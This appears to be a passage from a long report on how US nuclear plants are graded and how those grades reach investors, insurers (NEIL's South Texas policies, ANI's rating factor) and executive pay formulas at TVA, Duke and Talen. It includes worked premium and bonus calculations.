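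The main complaint was that the public, state officials and people in finance misunderstood the scale. A 3 meant that performance was acceptable and the plant met the NRC's rules, but readers took it for a failing grade. One company wrote that the scores had been "punitive particularly from an economic perspective". Another said that state utility commissions misused them, and one warned that some financiers drew conclusions from how long the NRC waited between assessments. Some owners wanted words such as "superior" and "good" instead of numbers.

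No state, public interest group or member of the public replied, so the evidence that investors misread the scores came from the companies being scored. The NRC treated the scores as a meaningful ranking. In fiscal year 1995, seven sites earned a 1 in all four areas, and the NRC planned to inspect them less. Six sites had at least one 3, and it planned to inspect the areas that scored a 3 more. An investor who saw a 3 as a bad sign may have been reading it much as the NRC did.

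Companies had been making this complaint for more than seven years, and each time the commissioners had decided that the benefits of the scores outweighed the drawbacks. The NRC suspended SALP in 1998 and replaced it in 2000 with the Reactor Oversight Process, which is still in use. The process assigns colours to individual inspection findings and indicators, from green (least serious) to red (most serious), and the NRC increases its oversight as a plant's results get worse. The results are public, but they do not include an overall score for the plant.

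The NRC could publish scores for so long because the law requires plant owners to admit its inspectors. INPO has no such power and depends on its members' cooperation. SALP therefore shows that public grading of nuclear plants is possible, but not that a voluntary body could publish its grades and still learn as much from its members.

### What investors can find out

Investors can read the NRC's inspection findings, its indicators and owners' reports of unplanned events. The NRC also posts every reactor's power level each day, so they can see an unexpected shutdown almost at once. If the 1,000-megawatt plant in the earlier example lost its transformer for 35 days, it would fail to produce 840,000 megawatt-hours, worth $33.6 million at a hypothetical price of $40 each. Investors could estimate that loss before the company reported its results, but they could not tell whether INPO's evaluators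 had criticised the transformer's upkeep two years earlier.

Financial analysts have mostly watched plants' output and cost. *Nuclear Power Financial Indicators for a Competitive Market* (Bonnie, 2001) surveyed 24 analysts for the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, and 16 replied. All 16 used a plant's capacity factor, and about two-thirds used its production cost. When they ranked twelve less measurable factors, a plant's operating history came first, its relations with the NRC fifth and its staff eleventh. They relied on the NRC for plants' safety records and on company filings and interviews with managers for much of their other information.

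Bonnie listed the INPO index among the useful measures but noted that it was not generally public and that owners could choose to share it with Wall Street. An owner with a good score has more reason to share it than one with a bad score, so the scores investors see may make the industry look better than it is.

Company filings can reveal the cost of a long shutdown or a large NRC penalty. Securities rules require companies to disclose important risks but do not mention INPO ratings, so each company must judge whether a poor rating is important enough to report. Some filings include INPO index results because executives' bonuses depend on them.

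Rate cases are another possible source of information about plants whose owners need state approval for the prices they charge. Much of the evidence in these proceedings is public, and regulators can ask why a plant shut down and whether customers should pay for the electricity that replaced its output. Pate's letter and the complaints about SALP suggest that state regulators wanted this kind of information and that some were already using it.

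Disclosures of INPO's judgements are harder to find. The clearest are the early evaluations, such as Hatch's, that the NRC (2020) released, but they date from when INPO was only beginning to give plants overall assessments. The WANO index that Ontario Power Generation has published is a score calculated from operating data, not a rating by evaluators.

Neither these disclosures nor Bonnie's survey shows how a share price or credit rating responds when a plant rating becomes public. The survey asked analysts which measures they used, not how they reacted to them. A poor rating could lower a company's value if it led investors to expect a long shutdown they had not foreseen. It might have very little effect if investors already knew of the plant's problems from the NRC's findings and the plant's output.

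## How does NEIL use INPO membership and ratings?

NEIL's written policies tie a plant's insurance to INPO, but more narrowly than most accounts suggest. In 2014 the owners of a Texas plant could lose their cover if they did not disclose that they had lost INPO membership, and they had to pay more if INPO gave the plant a 5, its worst rating. INPO says its evaluations affect insurance rates more widely, but the amounts do not appear to be public. NEIL's most detailed powers rest on its own inspections and engineering standards. If an owner does not meet the standards, NEIL can charge more, raise the deductible or suspend part of the cover.

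### The South Texas policies

The best evidence comes from the 2014 insurance policies of the South Texas Project, a two-reactor nuclear plant. Nuclear operators report their insurance to the NRC each year. In February 2015 the plant's operator attached the wrong year's papers, and that November it sent the 2014 policies with a letter titled *Errata- Nuclear Insurance Protection* (Clark, 2015).

South Texas's primary policy ran for a year from 1 April 2014 and had a premium of $4,785,000. After the owners had paid the first $2.5 million of a loss, NEIL would pay up to $1.5 billion for any one accident. An excess policy added up to $1.25 billion for costs such as protecting the public and decommissioning the plant after a very serious accident. South Texas shared that policy with Diablo Canyon, a plant in California, and paid $658,214 for its part.

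The wording was probably standard at the time, because Diablo Canyon's owner accepted the same excess policy, including its clauses on INPO. NEIL may have changed its terms since then. The policies refer to a manual that NEIL uses to set premiums but do not reproduce it. Any discount for a good INPO rating would probably be in that manual, which NEIL's board can revise.

### Does NEIL require INPO membership?

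Both South Texas policies would end automatically if INPO suspended or cancelled the company's membership and the company failed to tell NEIL within five business days of hearing about it. If NEIL found out from someone else in that time, the policies would continue. Taken literally, the clause requires policyholders to report the loss of membership but does not require them to be members.

Even if a company reported the loss promptly, NEIL's board could cancel either policy at any time with 60 days' written notice, and the cancellation clause did not limit its reasons. The company had also agreed that NEIL could see INPO's final evaluation reports as soon as INPO sent them out. If INPO stopped evaluating the plant, NEIL would lose one of its main sources of information about it.

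NEIL may have a stricter rule in its bye-laws, which each policyholder accepts on becoming a member. These could make INPO membership a condition of joining. Jack Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, writes on his Substack that a US plant outside INPO would find it "nearly impossible to obtain insurance". He gives no source, but the 2014 policies make the claim believable.

Any such rule probably does not apply to every plant the NEIL group insures. An Irish subsidiary insures nuclear plants in the European Union, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024). Romania is the only EU country where INPO says it has member utilities. For plants in the EU, NEIL may accept other evidence, such as WANO's reviews.

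The clause also seems never to have been invoked. According to INPO, every US licence holder has kept continuous membership. Owners may stay because they fear losing their insurance, or they may value INPO enough to stay anyway, and their unbroken membership is consistent with both explanations.

New reactor companies may provide the first test of whether NEIL treats INPO membership as essential, if one that has stayed out of INPO builds a reactor and asks NEIL to cover it. In July 2026 TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO as a member, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*. It plans to apply for an operating licence by March 2028, so it joined well before it would have a running reactor to insure. Its chief executive presented the decision as a commitment to safety. Insurance may also have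 played a part, but that is a guess.

The duty to report a loss of INPO membership is documented, and it is reasonable to infer from the clauses around it that an American owner could not stay insured for long without INPO.

### Does a poor rating raise the premium?

If INPO gave the South Texas plant a rating of 5 ("category Number Five"), the company had to tell NEIL within seven days of learning of it. The company then had to pay an additional premium within 20 business days of NEIL's demand. The policies do not give the amount.

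NEIL would have received the evaluation report anyway, but perhaps not until weeks after the exit meeting, so it would learn the rating sooner under the seven-day rule. NEIL's obligations under the policy also depended on the owner reporting the rating, so NEIL could have argued that it owed nothing for an accident at a plant whose owner had hidden a rating of 5. Hiding the rating could therefore cost the owner far more than the extra premium.

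The clause would rarely matter, because INPO almost never gives a 5. The South Texas policies have no similar clause for a 4.

For the other ratings, the evidence comes from insiders' statements. INPO says its results affect insurance rates, and it is well placed to know because its members pay the premiums. But it did not explain whether NEIL uses the rating itself or the findings behind it. Camacho writes that INPO's practices are a key reference for insurers deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge, but he does not name a source.

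Whether NEIL bases premiums on the INPO rating or on the findings behind it matters to a plant's managers. If NEIL gave a fixed discount for each grade, moving from a 3 to a 2 would save the plant a definite amount. If NEIL's engineers instead read the reports and used their judgement, a plant rated 3 might pay no more than one rated 2, provided its problems were unlikely to damage equipment. A chief executive could then improve the rating without lowering the premium.

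Changes in a plant's premium cannot settle the question either. The premium for South Texas was $1,963,000 for the year from October 2006, according to NEIL's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2006). It rose by 144 percent over seven and a half years. NEIL may have been offering more cover, expecting costlier repairs, recouping losses at other plants or judging South Texas to be a greater risk. To separate these causes, an outsider would need the premiums, ratings and amounts of cover for many plants over several years.

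### What NEIL can do after its own inspections

NEIL also inspects plants itself. Under the South Texas policies, NEIL or its representative could inspect at any reasonable time. It judges plants against its Loss Control Standards, a set of procedures and technical requirements meant to reduce insured losses. Property must meet some of these to be insurable. The standards' purpose is narrower than INPO's, since a weakness in training or leadership might not breach any of them.

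Suppose NEIL learned that a fire pump at South Texas fell below a minimum requirement, and wrote to the company on 1 June. The letter would set out any premium surcharge and any increase in the deductible, using the schedules in NEIL's manual. Unless NEIL chose other dates, the increases would take effect on 2 July, and the company would have to pay the surcharge for the rest of the year by 11 July. NEIL would refund part of that payment once it ended the surcharge. If the fault lasted until renewal, the company would owe a full year's surcharge on top of its new premium.

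The company could ask for a variance, which is permission to depart from the standard. NEIL would not apply the increases while it considered the request. If NEIL refused, the increases would apply from 2 July, even if an accident had happened in the meantime. The company could also give up the cover concerned instead of making the repair.

NEIL could act faster if it found a dangerous condition. Its representative could ask the company to take equipment out of service at once or fix the problem. If the company did not comply, NEIL could immediately suspend cover for that equipment and for any damage the company could have avoided by complying. The company could still claim for later damage if it proved that the damage had nothing to do with the problem.

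NEIL could also suspend cover if the NRC suspended or revoked the plant's licence, ordered a shutdown or issued an order keeping a reactor shut. The NRC's public decisions could thus affect a plant's insurance more severely than INPO's private ratings, since a rating of 5 only raised the premium.

NEIL limited its cover at South Texas. An attachment to the primary policy excludes fire damage to several minor buildings, including combustible trailers and sheds that did not meet NEIL's minimum requirements, as well as a laboratory, an oil store and a paint building. Another attachment limits NEIL's payment for a fire at any of five warehouses to $75 million. The insured company may have preferred to go without some of this cover rather than improve the buildings. Even so, NEIL applied its own standards when it excluded the substandard trailers and sheds, and INPO's rating played no visible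 part in the exclusion.

A company that disagrees with NEIL can ask for a "senior peer review". Five employees of other NEIL members usually hear both sides and write a nonbinding opinion. If the dispute continues, it goes to binding arbitration. The proceedings are confidential, but NEIL's other policyholders can read the arbitrators' decision after NEIL removes proprietary details. A company that fights a surcharge therefore risks revealing its problems to other nuclear companies.

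NEIL had the power to cancel a plant's entire cover, but there appears to be no public case of it doing so to a US plant over poor performance. NEIL reads INPO's evaluations partly to judge whether a plant is insurable, so a very bad one could perhaps lead to cancellation, though the cancellation clauses contain nothing about ratings.

### Deductibles, retrospective premiums and surplus

A deductible reduces moral hazard by making the owner pay the first part of any loss. At South Texas, the deductible was $2.5 million for most accidents. For a hurricane, flood or earthquake, it was $10 million plus a tenth of the loss above that, up to a total of $59 million. The owners would pay that full $59 million if a hurricane caused $500 million of damage. NEIL could also raise the deductible if the plant fell short of NEIL's standards.

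The policy also left owners with most of the cost of neglect. It covered sudden accidents, but not corrosion, metal fatigue or ordinary wear. If a corroded pipe burst and flooded a room, NEIL might pay for the flood damage but not for the pipe. Under terms like these, an owner would probably have to pay to replace a corroded reactor lid like the one at Davis-Besse.

The retrospective premium makes owners pay for accidents at other plants as well. For South Texas the maximum, ten times the annual premium, was $47,850,000 under the primary policy and $6,582,140 under the excess policy, a total of about $54.4 million. NEIL's board would decide how much it needed, and the company would have 20 business days to pay. NEIL could demand payment for up to six years after the policy year ended. A surcharge for breaking NEIL's standards would also increase a member's share, up to the same maximum.

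By comparison, under the 2025 limit of about $158 million per reactor, the owners of the two South Texas reactors could owe about $316 million for an accident that harmed the public anywhere in the country. NEIL's retrospective premium is therefore the smaller of the two charges that owners might face after a disaster at another plant.

The retrospective premium can affect a member even without an accident. NEIL's board could require a member to show that it could pay, through a letter of credit, a guarantee, insurance or a cash deposit. The board could demand a deposit from one member alone, and for South Texas the deposit under the primary policy could be up to the full $47.85 million. The power exists to protect NEIL against members that run out of money, but an owner with a badly run plant and weak finances could find it more alarming than a surcharge.

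The link to performance also depends on how NEIL divides any surplus it returns to members. If it paid members in proportion to their premiums, a plant with a surcharge would get part of that surcharge back. Paying more to well-run plants would act as a second discount. The rules are probably in NEIL's bye-laws, which form part of each policy but are not among the South Texas papers.

### ANI's engineering rating factor

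ANI, the liability insurer, adjusts each plant's premium for performance through an "engineering rating factor". According to a 2004 account, the factor ranged from a 20 percent credit for the best plants to a 30 percent surcharge for the worst. These figures give a rough idea of how much a nuclear insurer has varied its price with performance, but they are second-hand, and ANI may have changed the range since then. ANI's own description of its policies does not mention the factor.

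ANI cannot have relied heavily on INPO's ratings when GAO looked into this in 1991, because INPO was not giving ANI its evaluation reports. Owners could have shared their ratings with ANI, though, and a factor based on other information might still rank plants in roughly the same order as INPO.

The average liability premium was about $1.5 million per site in 2025. A 20 percent credit would lower it to $1.2 million, and a 30 percent surcharge would raise it to $1.95 million. The $750,000 difference is less than the value of one day's output from a 1,000-megawatt reactor, which is $960,000 at a hypothetical price of $40 per megawatt-hour.

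ANI also has an interest in how well NEIL judges its members, because ANI's pool reinsures NEIL, taking on part of its large losses in return for a premium. The pool covers essentially the same sites that ANI insures against claims from the public. Insurers that do not run reactors therefore share the cost if NEIL underestimates a plant's risk. They might press NEIL to keep its standards high, but ANI does not describe doing so.

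### What a premium adjustment might be worth

This hypothetical example applies ANI's range to the South Texas property premium. NEIL may use a different range or reward good performance in another way.

With a 20 percent credit, the premium of $4,785,000 would fall to about $3.83 million. With a 30 percent surcharge, it would rise to about $6.22 million. The worst plants would therefore pay about $2.39 million a year more than the best. Since INPO visits about every two years, a plant might pay the surcharge for two years before it could earn a better rating, for a total of $4.785 million more than the best plants.

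That is a lot of money for a department manager, but the plant's other costs are much larger. Place, the INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. The 35-day transformer failure at the hypothetical 1,000-megawatt plant would cost $33.6 million in lost sales, not counting repairs or any payout from an outage policy.

| Cost to the plant's owners | Amount | Compared with the premium gap |
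|---|---|---|
| Gap between best and worst premium, per year | $2.39 million | 1 |
| Usual deductible for one accident | $2.5 million | 1.04 times |
| Recovery from a simple emergency shutdown | about $10 million | about 4 times |
| Lost sales in a 35-day shutdown | $33.6 million | 14 times |
| Largest retrospective demand under the primary policy | $47.85 million | 20 times |

The comparison understates the premium's importance, because the owners would pay the premium every year, while a long shutdown might never happen. Cutting the yearly chance of the 35-day shutdown by about seven percentage points would save the owners $2.39 million a year on average. A cut that large would be a substantial improvement, because long shutdowns are uncommon at well-run plants. An owner who compared average costs might therefore take the premium seriously.

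Insurance discounts might matter most for problems that do not threaten production. The unofficial notes on the control panels at Hatch were unlikely to stop the plant from running, so its owner had little financial reason to remove them. Removing them cost almost nothing, so a small discount would have been enough to justify it, but it would not persuade an owner to spend $50 million on new equipment unless the equipment also made a shutdown less likely.

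Who pays the surcharge also matters. San Antonio and Austin together own 56 percent of the South Texas plant. Their city utilities have no shareholders, so a higher premium would probably be paid by customers or leave the cities with less money. Austin's share of the gap would be about $383,000 a year. Where a state regulator sets a utility's prices, the company may also be able to pass the premium on to customers. In either case, the plant's managers might hardly notice the cost unless their superiors raised it with them.

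NEIL's actual adjustments could be much larger than ANI's, but a surcharge would have to be about seven times the whole premium to match the loss from the 35-day shutdown.

### Why access to insurance may matter more than its price

Losing NEIL's coverage would hurt an owner far more than any likely surcharge. The owner would bear the cost of a ruined plant alone. Because no one else sells the insurance the NRC requires, it would also have to find another way to show the agency that it could pay to clean up the site. If NEIL would cancel the coverage of an owner that left INPO, every owner has a strong reason to stay, even if its rating never changes its premium.

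This kind of pressure keeps owners in INPO and may force the worst plants to improve, but unlike a discount, it gives a plant rated 3 no reason to aim for a 1. The threat is also weaker if owners doubt that NEIL would carry it out. If NEIL cancelled a policy, its members would no longer pay for damage to that plant, but they would still have to help pay the public's claims after an accident there and would suffer from the damage to the industry's reputation. They would usually do better to get the plant repaired while it was still insured. NEIL's smaller penalties, such as suspending cover for one piece of equipment, are more credible because they are easier to use.

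Two anecdotes on Devanney's Substack point in different directions, and neither is strong evidence. Devanney writes that the manager of a university research reactor worried far more about his insurer's inspectors than about the NRC's. That reactor did not belong to INPO, so the insurer had influence without it. A reader who had apparently worked at a power plant commented that staff there would "bend over backwards to please INPO" but fight the NRC when they thought they were right. The comment fits the idea that INPO's opinion carries weight, but it does not show whether staff cared about insurance, their bosses' reputations or INPO's expertise.

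After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the presidential commission on the spill considered an oil industry body modelled on INPO. The commission's co-chair, Bill Reilly, said it might recommend giving evaluations of drilling projects to insurers and government regulators, according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). Sharing evaluations with regulators would go further than INPO does, since NRC inspectors have only been able to read INPO's reports at the plant.

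The Oil Spill Commission emphasised survival over insurance premiums in explaining why dangerous industries become safer. Its *Changing Business as Usual* argues that the public and the government would not let airlines or nuclear plants keep operating if they had many accidents. The commission wanted oil companies' chief executives to put pressure on one another. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the commission's view that an industry's reputation, and perhaps its viability, depends on "its lowest-performing members".

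The commission found another problem that could affect any insurer relying on an industry's own standards. The American Petroleum Institute (API) wrote safety standards for oil drilling while lobbying for oil companies. An industry representative told the commission that API's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", meaning a level almost every company could already meet. If an insurer had based its prices on those standards, nearly all its customers would have qualified for the lowest price. INPO leaves lobbying to NEI and sets standards that even good plants struggle to meet, which makes its judgements more useful to NEIL. NEIL's own standards would also give it some protection if INPO became more lenient.

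Devanney sees INPO's position between the owners and the insurers as a flaw. He argues that large utilities control INPO, that its monopoly makes it wasteful, and that a plant's INPO dues are about as large as its liability premium. The dues comparison seems about right, since INPO's budget of about $110 million comes to roughly $1.2 million for each of the 95 US reactors. At that rate, a two-reactor plant would pay about $2.3 million a year, nearly as much as the gap between the best and worst premiums in the South Texas example. If owners belonged only to get lower premiums, INPO would hardly be worth the dues. Membership makes more sense if it gives them access to insurance, fewer shutdowns or protection from one another's mistakes.

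He would have inspectors report directly to insurers and let plants choose among competing inspection companies that the insurers accept. Ship inspection works in much the same way. The plan would give insurers more control over what inspectors look for, but because plant owners also own NEIL, inspections would not be independent of the owners unless outside insurers entered the market. Competing inspectors might also be lenient to win business. Insurers would have good reason to reject lenient inspectors, since they would pay for the accidents, but they would have to notice the leniency before an accident happened.

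## How do utilities tie executive pay to INPO measures?

Nuclear performance plays a small part in executive pay at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), Duke Energy and Talen Energy, and none of them uses INPO's plant rating in a pay formula. TVA, a federally owned power company, comes closest, basing 15 percent of its latest long-term awards on a score that is probably the INPO index. In 2025 the score was too low to earn executives anything for that part, but the other measures brought the whole award to 98 percent of its target. Talen mentioned its plant's standing with INPO when it explained its nuclear chief's 2024 bonus. Duke counts how much power its reactors could produce but uses no INPO measure.

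A bonus could influence managers more than an insurance surcharge does, because the money is their own. How much more depends on the details of the plan.

### How a bonus plan works

A listed US company explains its executives' pay in the proxy statement it sends shareholders before each annual meeting. The board's compensation committee chooses the measures, sets the goals and approves the payments. TVA has no shareholders, but it publishes similar details.

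Brad Berryman ran Talen Energy's nuclear business for most of 2025. His target bonus, the amount he would receive if the company exactly met its goals and nobody adjusted the result, was $550,000, equal to his salary at the start of the year. Talen used four measures to set bonuses that year. Adjusted EBITDA (roughly profit before interest, tax and depreciation) and free cash flow each counted for 30 percent. Injuries that kept people off work and forced outages across all the company's power stations each counted for 20 percent.

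The committee had set a threshold, a target and a maximum for each measure. A result below the threshold earned nothing. Reaching the threshold earned half of that part of the bonus, reaching the target earned all of it and reaching the maximum earned double, with proportional amounts in between. Adjusted EBITDA was $1.035 billion, nine-tenths of the way from the $900 million threshold to the $1.05 billion target, so it earned 95 percent. Multiplied by its 30 percent weight, it added 28.5 points to the total. Cash flow added about 38 points and safety about 33. Forced outages added none because they were worse than the threshold. The committee certified a total of 100.2 percent.

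Talen then applied an individual multiplier, which can range from 0 to 150 percent. The chief executive and the president rate the other executives and set their multipliers in consultation with the committee. Berryman received $743,985, which works out to a multiplier of 135 percent.

Other boards keep similar powers. Duke's committee can raise or cut the corporate part of a bonus by up to 25 percent, though it chose not to for 2025. TVA's board can change a long-term award to account for important events not reflected in the formula.

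Long-term awards usually cover about three years and can be much larger than annual bonuses. Duke and Talen pay them at least partly in shares, and TVA pays them in cash.

### What TVA, Duke and Talen measure

The table shows how each company's pay plan treats nuclear performance. Duke's figures come from its proxy statement (Duke Energy, 2026). Talen's 2024 figures come from its *Notice of 2025 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (Talen Energy, 2025).

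| Plan | Measure that covers nuclear plants | Weight | Threshold, target, maximum | Result | What it earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVA annual, 2025 | Output lost between refuelling shutdowns | 15% | 2.77%, 2.00%, 1.23% | 9.84% | Nothing |
| TVA long-term, 2023–2025 | Score out of 100, probably the INPO index | 15% | 94.4, 96.0, 98.6 | 82.3 | Nothing |
| Duke Energy annual, 2025 | Reactors' capability factor, within a reliability index | 1% | 25, 100, 175 for the whole index | 103.64 for the whole index | 103.64% of target for the whole index |
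| Talen Energy annual, 2024 | INPO standing, cited in the nuclear chief's review | None fixed | None | Standing "restored" | Multiplier of 135% |
| Talen Energy annual, 2025 | Forced outages at all power stations | 20% | 4.46%, 2.97%, 1.49% | 4.91% | Nothing |

TVA calls its long-term measure "External Performance Indicators for the TVA Nuclear Fleet" and describes it as a weighted combination of standard industry indicators, scored out of 100. It regards the measure as a recognised standard for safety and reliability. TVA does not name INPO, and its description fits both the INPO index and the similar WANO index, so the link to INPO is an inference, though a strong one.

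TVA's measures cover all its senior executives, including those with no nuclear duties. The annual formula also sets payments under Winning Performance, TVA's bonus plan for the wider workforce, so a control-room operator's bonus depends on the same company-wide result as the finance chief's.

Duke's nuclear measure is one of six in a reliability index and makes up a fifth of it. The index counts for 5 percent of the annual bonus, so the nuclear measure counts for 1 percent. Duke's long-term share awards depend on earnings per share, shareholder return compared with other companies, and employee injuries.

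It is harder to tell which companies have dropped an INPO measure. TVA's board had a "Revision of Approved Long-term Incentive Plan Measures and Goals" on the agenda for its February 2026 meeting (Federal Register, 2026), three months after TVA reported that the nuclear score had earned nothing. The agenda gives no details, so the board may have changed the nuclear measure, its goals or something unrelated. TVA's next annual report, expected in November 2026, may clarify this.

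### From a score of 82.3 to dollars

Donald Moul became TVA's chief executive in April 2025. His target for the 2023–2025 long-term award was $1,425,000. The table applies TVA's published goals and results to that amount.

| Measure | Weight | Payment on target | Share of target earned | Payment earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of power, excluding fuel | 45% | $641,250 | 69% | $443,942 |
| Power cuts to customers | 30% | $427,500 | 200% | $855,000 |
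| Nuclear score | 15% | $213,750 | 0% | $0 |
| Survey of customers and partners | 10% | $142,500 | 71% | $101,531 |
| Total | 100% | $1,425,000 | 98% | $1,400,473 |

TVA rounded the total to 98 percent and paid him $1,396,500.

The nuclear score was 12.1 points below the threshold. TVA attributed the shortfall to unplanned shutdowns and power reductions at all its nuclear sites. Moul received $213,750 less than he would have for a score of exactly 96.0, and $427,500 less than the maximum. His predecessor, Jeffrey Lyash, had a larger target of about $3.43 million, so he received about $514,000 less than he would have for a score on target.

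Those are large sums, but the executives could more than make up for them on other measures. Customers averaged so few power cuts over the three years that the outage measure paid Moul twice its target. The extra $427,500 was double what he lost by missing the target on the nuclear score.

The annual bonus worked the same way. The nuclear measure added nothing, but TVA spent much less than planned on operations, maintenance and routine investment, which added 80 percentage points. The other measures brought the total to 145.6 percent of target. Moul received $1,411,271, about $775,000 of it for low spending. Because TVA has no shareholders, the spending measure is its closest equivalent to an earnings measure.

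The TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Independent Report on the Agreed-Upon Procedures for TVA Fiscal Year 2025 Performance* (2025) supports the annual figures. The inspectors found that the board had properly approved the goals, the results matched TVA's records and the arithmetic was correct. They gave no opinion on the measures themselves, and TVA's managers chose the checks.

At Duke, the contrast with earnings is sharper. Harry Sideris, the chief executive, had a target bonus of $1,721,250 for 2025. About $17,200 of that was tied to the nuclear measure, which could have paid him at most about $30,000. The earnings-per-share measure paid him about $918,000. His share awards for the year had a target value of 750 percent of his salary, or about $9.75 million. An extra cent of earnings per share was worth far more to him than any likely change in reactor performance, except where that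 change affected earnings.

That exception matters because a long shutdown costs a company money in lost sales or repairs. A board could argue that earnings already reward good nuclear performance and that a separate measure would count it twice. The argument works for failures that stop production but works badly for the kind of weakness INPO's evaluators look for, such as careless control-room habits, which may cost the company nothing for years.

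### Talen's remark about INPO

Berryman's 2024 bonus is the only one of these payments that a company explicitly linked to INPO. Talen's four measures all reached their maximum that year, so the formula paid 200 percent. To explain his individual multiplier, Talen credited Berryman with the "restoration of the Susquehanna station INPO standing to match our highest-performing peers". It also cited higher output, lower costs, the plant's response to NRC inspections and several fuel purchases.

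Berryman's target was $550,000. The formula alone would have paid him $1,100,000, but he received $1,485,000, so his multiplier was 135 percent and added $385,000. The same arithmetic gives 135 percent for each of the other four executives in the proxy statement, among them the general counsel, whose achievements included a stock exchange listing. Berryman's improvement of the plant's standing with INPO may have been essential to his multiplier, or it may have made no difference.

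Even if INPO's opinion accounted for the whole $385,000, other parts of his pay were larger. The two financial measures earned him $660,000 before the multiplier. In 2023 he had also received share awards with a target value of $6.6 million, meant to cover three years. The share price would determine the value of most of them.

All five executives in the following year's proxy statement also had a multiplier of 135 percent. Talen Energy credited Berryman with keeping Susquehanna among the country's best-performing nuclear plants, but this time did not mention INPO in its explanation of his bonus. INPO's opinion never had a weight in the formula, so the company did not really drop a measure.

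### What these disclosures reveal

A company that ties bonuses to a score has to explain the payments, even if the score is embarrassing. TVA published its fleet's score of 82.3 out of 100 because its executives' pay depended on it, and would otherwise have had little reason to do so.

TVA's board set its goals so that a score below 94.4 earned no reward and 96.0 was only on target. This suggests that good fleets score in the high nineties, though TVA does not publish other companies' scores. An investor could also learn something from the score that the regulator's findings did not show. For 2025, the NRC put both Watts Bar reactors, in Tennessee, in the second of its five performance categories and TVA's other five reactors in the top one. No reactor in the country was in a lower category than Watts Bar's. Someone who read only the NRC's list would have thought TVA's fleet was doing fairly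 well.

Both could be right, because an index like INPO's penalises lost output, while the NRC's categories mainly concern safety. The score also covers the whole fleet, so it does not show which plant did worst or reveal the plant ratings.

Talen's remark to shareholders reveals less, but it is closer to the rating. It praises an executive for restoring Susquehanna's standing, so INPO's opinion of the plant had presumably fallen at some point before 2024. An investor could also infer that the plant now has one of the best ratings. Neither inference is certain, since "standing" might refer to the index or to INPO's monitoring categories.

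Companies can also publicize good ratings outside their pay reports. In slides for a New Jersey energy conference, PSEG (2025), which runs the state's Salem and Hope Creek plants, announced that INPO had rated all its units "Exemplary". INPO has not published a grade with that name. It probably means a 1, the best grade, but that is a guess. However, Hope Creek was in the NRC's second category for 2025. The two assessments look at different things, perhaps at different times, so PSEG's statement could be accurate, but the public cannot check it against INPO's report.

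PSEG could choose whether to advertise its INPO ratings, and an owner with poor ratings could say nothing. A bonus formula removes that choice as long as the company keeps the INPO measure in it even in bad years.

### Index or evaluators' judgement

A board that ties pay to an index score can set goals in advance, and outsiders can check the arithmetic, but managers can raise the score without making the plant safer. TVA's annual measure excludes output lost during refuelling shutdowns and some other losses that it treats as exempt. Suppose a valve starts to leak six months before the next refuelling. The output lost by shutting the reactor down to repair it would count against the managers' bonus, but output lost while repairing it during refuelling would not. Waiting is often sensible because the reactor will be off anyway, but the bonus gives managers a reason to wait even when it is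 unwise.

Managers can also argue about how to classify a loss. Duke's capability factor counts only losses within plant management's control. If a storm trips a reactor and a badly maintained switch delays the restart, the managers gain by blaming as much of the delay as possible on the storm.

TVA's long-term award covers three years, but the nuclear score came from 2025 results alone. An executive could also have scheduled a long repair for 2024 to keep some or all of it out of the score, depending on how far back the indicators' data goes.

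The plant rating is harder to manipulate in these ways, because evaluators can ask why a valve has been leaking for six months. But tying pay to it creates other problems. Workers would know that their comments to an evaluator could reduce their boss's pay, and their boss might know who had made them. This could make workers less candid, and INPO keeps its reports confidential to encourage candour. Evaluators might also hesitate to give a 3 if it would cut the pay of someone they know, especially since many of them work for other utilities whose plants INPO will visit later. Managers could put most of their effort into the weeks before a visit.

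A rating is also a poor fit for an annual bonus. INPO visits about every two years, so the same visit could count toward two bonuses. The scale has only five grades, and a plant already at 1, the top grade, can't improve. Shareholders could not verify the payment unless the company disclosed the rating. If the board relied on the chief executive to report the rating, it would be trusting the person whose bonus was at stake, but it could ask to see INPO's report instead.

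Talen uses judgement rather than a formula, so Berryman could not have calculated how much a better INPO standing would earn him. That left him little to manipulate, but it also meant shareholders could not tell whether the standing had raised his pay.

### Fixed goals or a place in the industry

A board can reward a fixed score, as TVA does, or a ranking among the company's peers, such as the top quarter of the industry. Executives usually know more than directors about what their plants can achieve, so they may persuade the board to accept an easy fixed goal. A board should be suspicious of results like TVA's on its spending measure, where the company spent $4.62 billion and the goal for the maximum payout was $4.94 billion. Executives may have found unexpected savings, postponed work or had too generous a budget, and a board can't tell which from the result alone.

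Tying bonuses to a comparison with the industry makes easy goals less of a problem, because executives cannot negotiate how other companies perform. But one company can then move up only if another moves down, which gives executives a reason to be less helpful to other utilities. INPO depends on utilities lending one another experts and sharing what went wrong at their plants. Where most plants have similar scores, a single unlucky equipment failure could also move a good fleet from the best quarter to the worst.

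### Fleet average or worst plant

A company's average score can hide a poorly performing plant. Under TVA's goals, a company with plants scoring 99, 99 and 90 would average 96.0 and earn its full target. If the board based pay on the lowest score instead, the 90 would fall below the threshold and the executives would get nothing. The lowest score seems to reflect the danger better, since a serious accident can happen at a single plant.

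Tying pay to either the average or the lowest plant score tempts executives to put their effort in the wrong place. With an average, they can raise the score at whichever plant is easiest to improve and neglect the difficult one. With the lowest score, the two good plants could slip from 99 to 91 without reducing anyone's pay. An executive might also close or sell the weakest plant, or refuse to take over a struggling one that the company could have improved. A board could reduce both problems by paying for the average but capping the payment if any plant falls below a minimum score.

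Talen's forced-outage measure combines its Susquehanna nuclear plant with its non-nuclear power stations. In 2025 the combined result was worse than the threshold, so executives earned nothing for it, although Talen considered Susquehanna one of the best nuclear plants in the country. In another year, good results at the other stations could hide a bad one at Susquehanna.

### A weighted measure or a condition

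When nuclear performance is one weighted measure among several, executives can fail on it and still do well overall, as TVA's did. They can also trade one measure for another. Between the target and the maximum, every extra $10 million of spending would have lowered TVA executives' annual bonus by about 3.2 points. To offset that, the spending would have had to cut the nuclear loss rate by about 0.16 percentage points in the same year, so a repair that prevented a breakdown three years later would have lowered their bonus that year.

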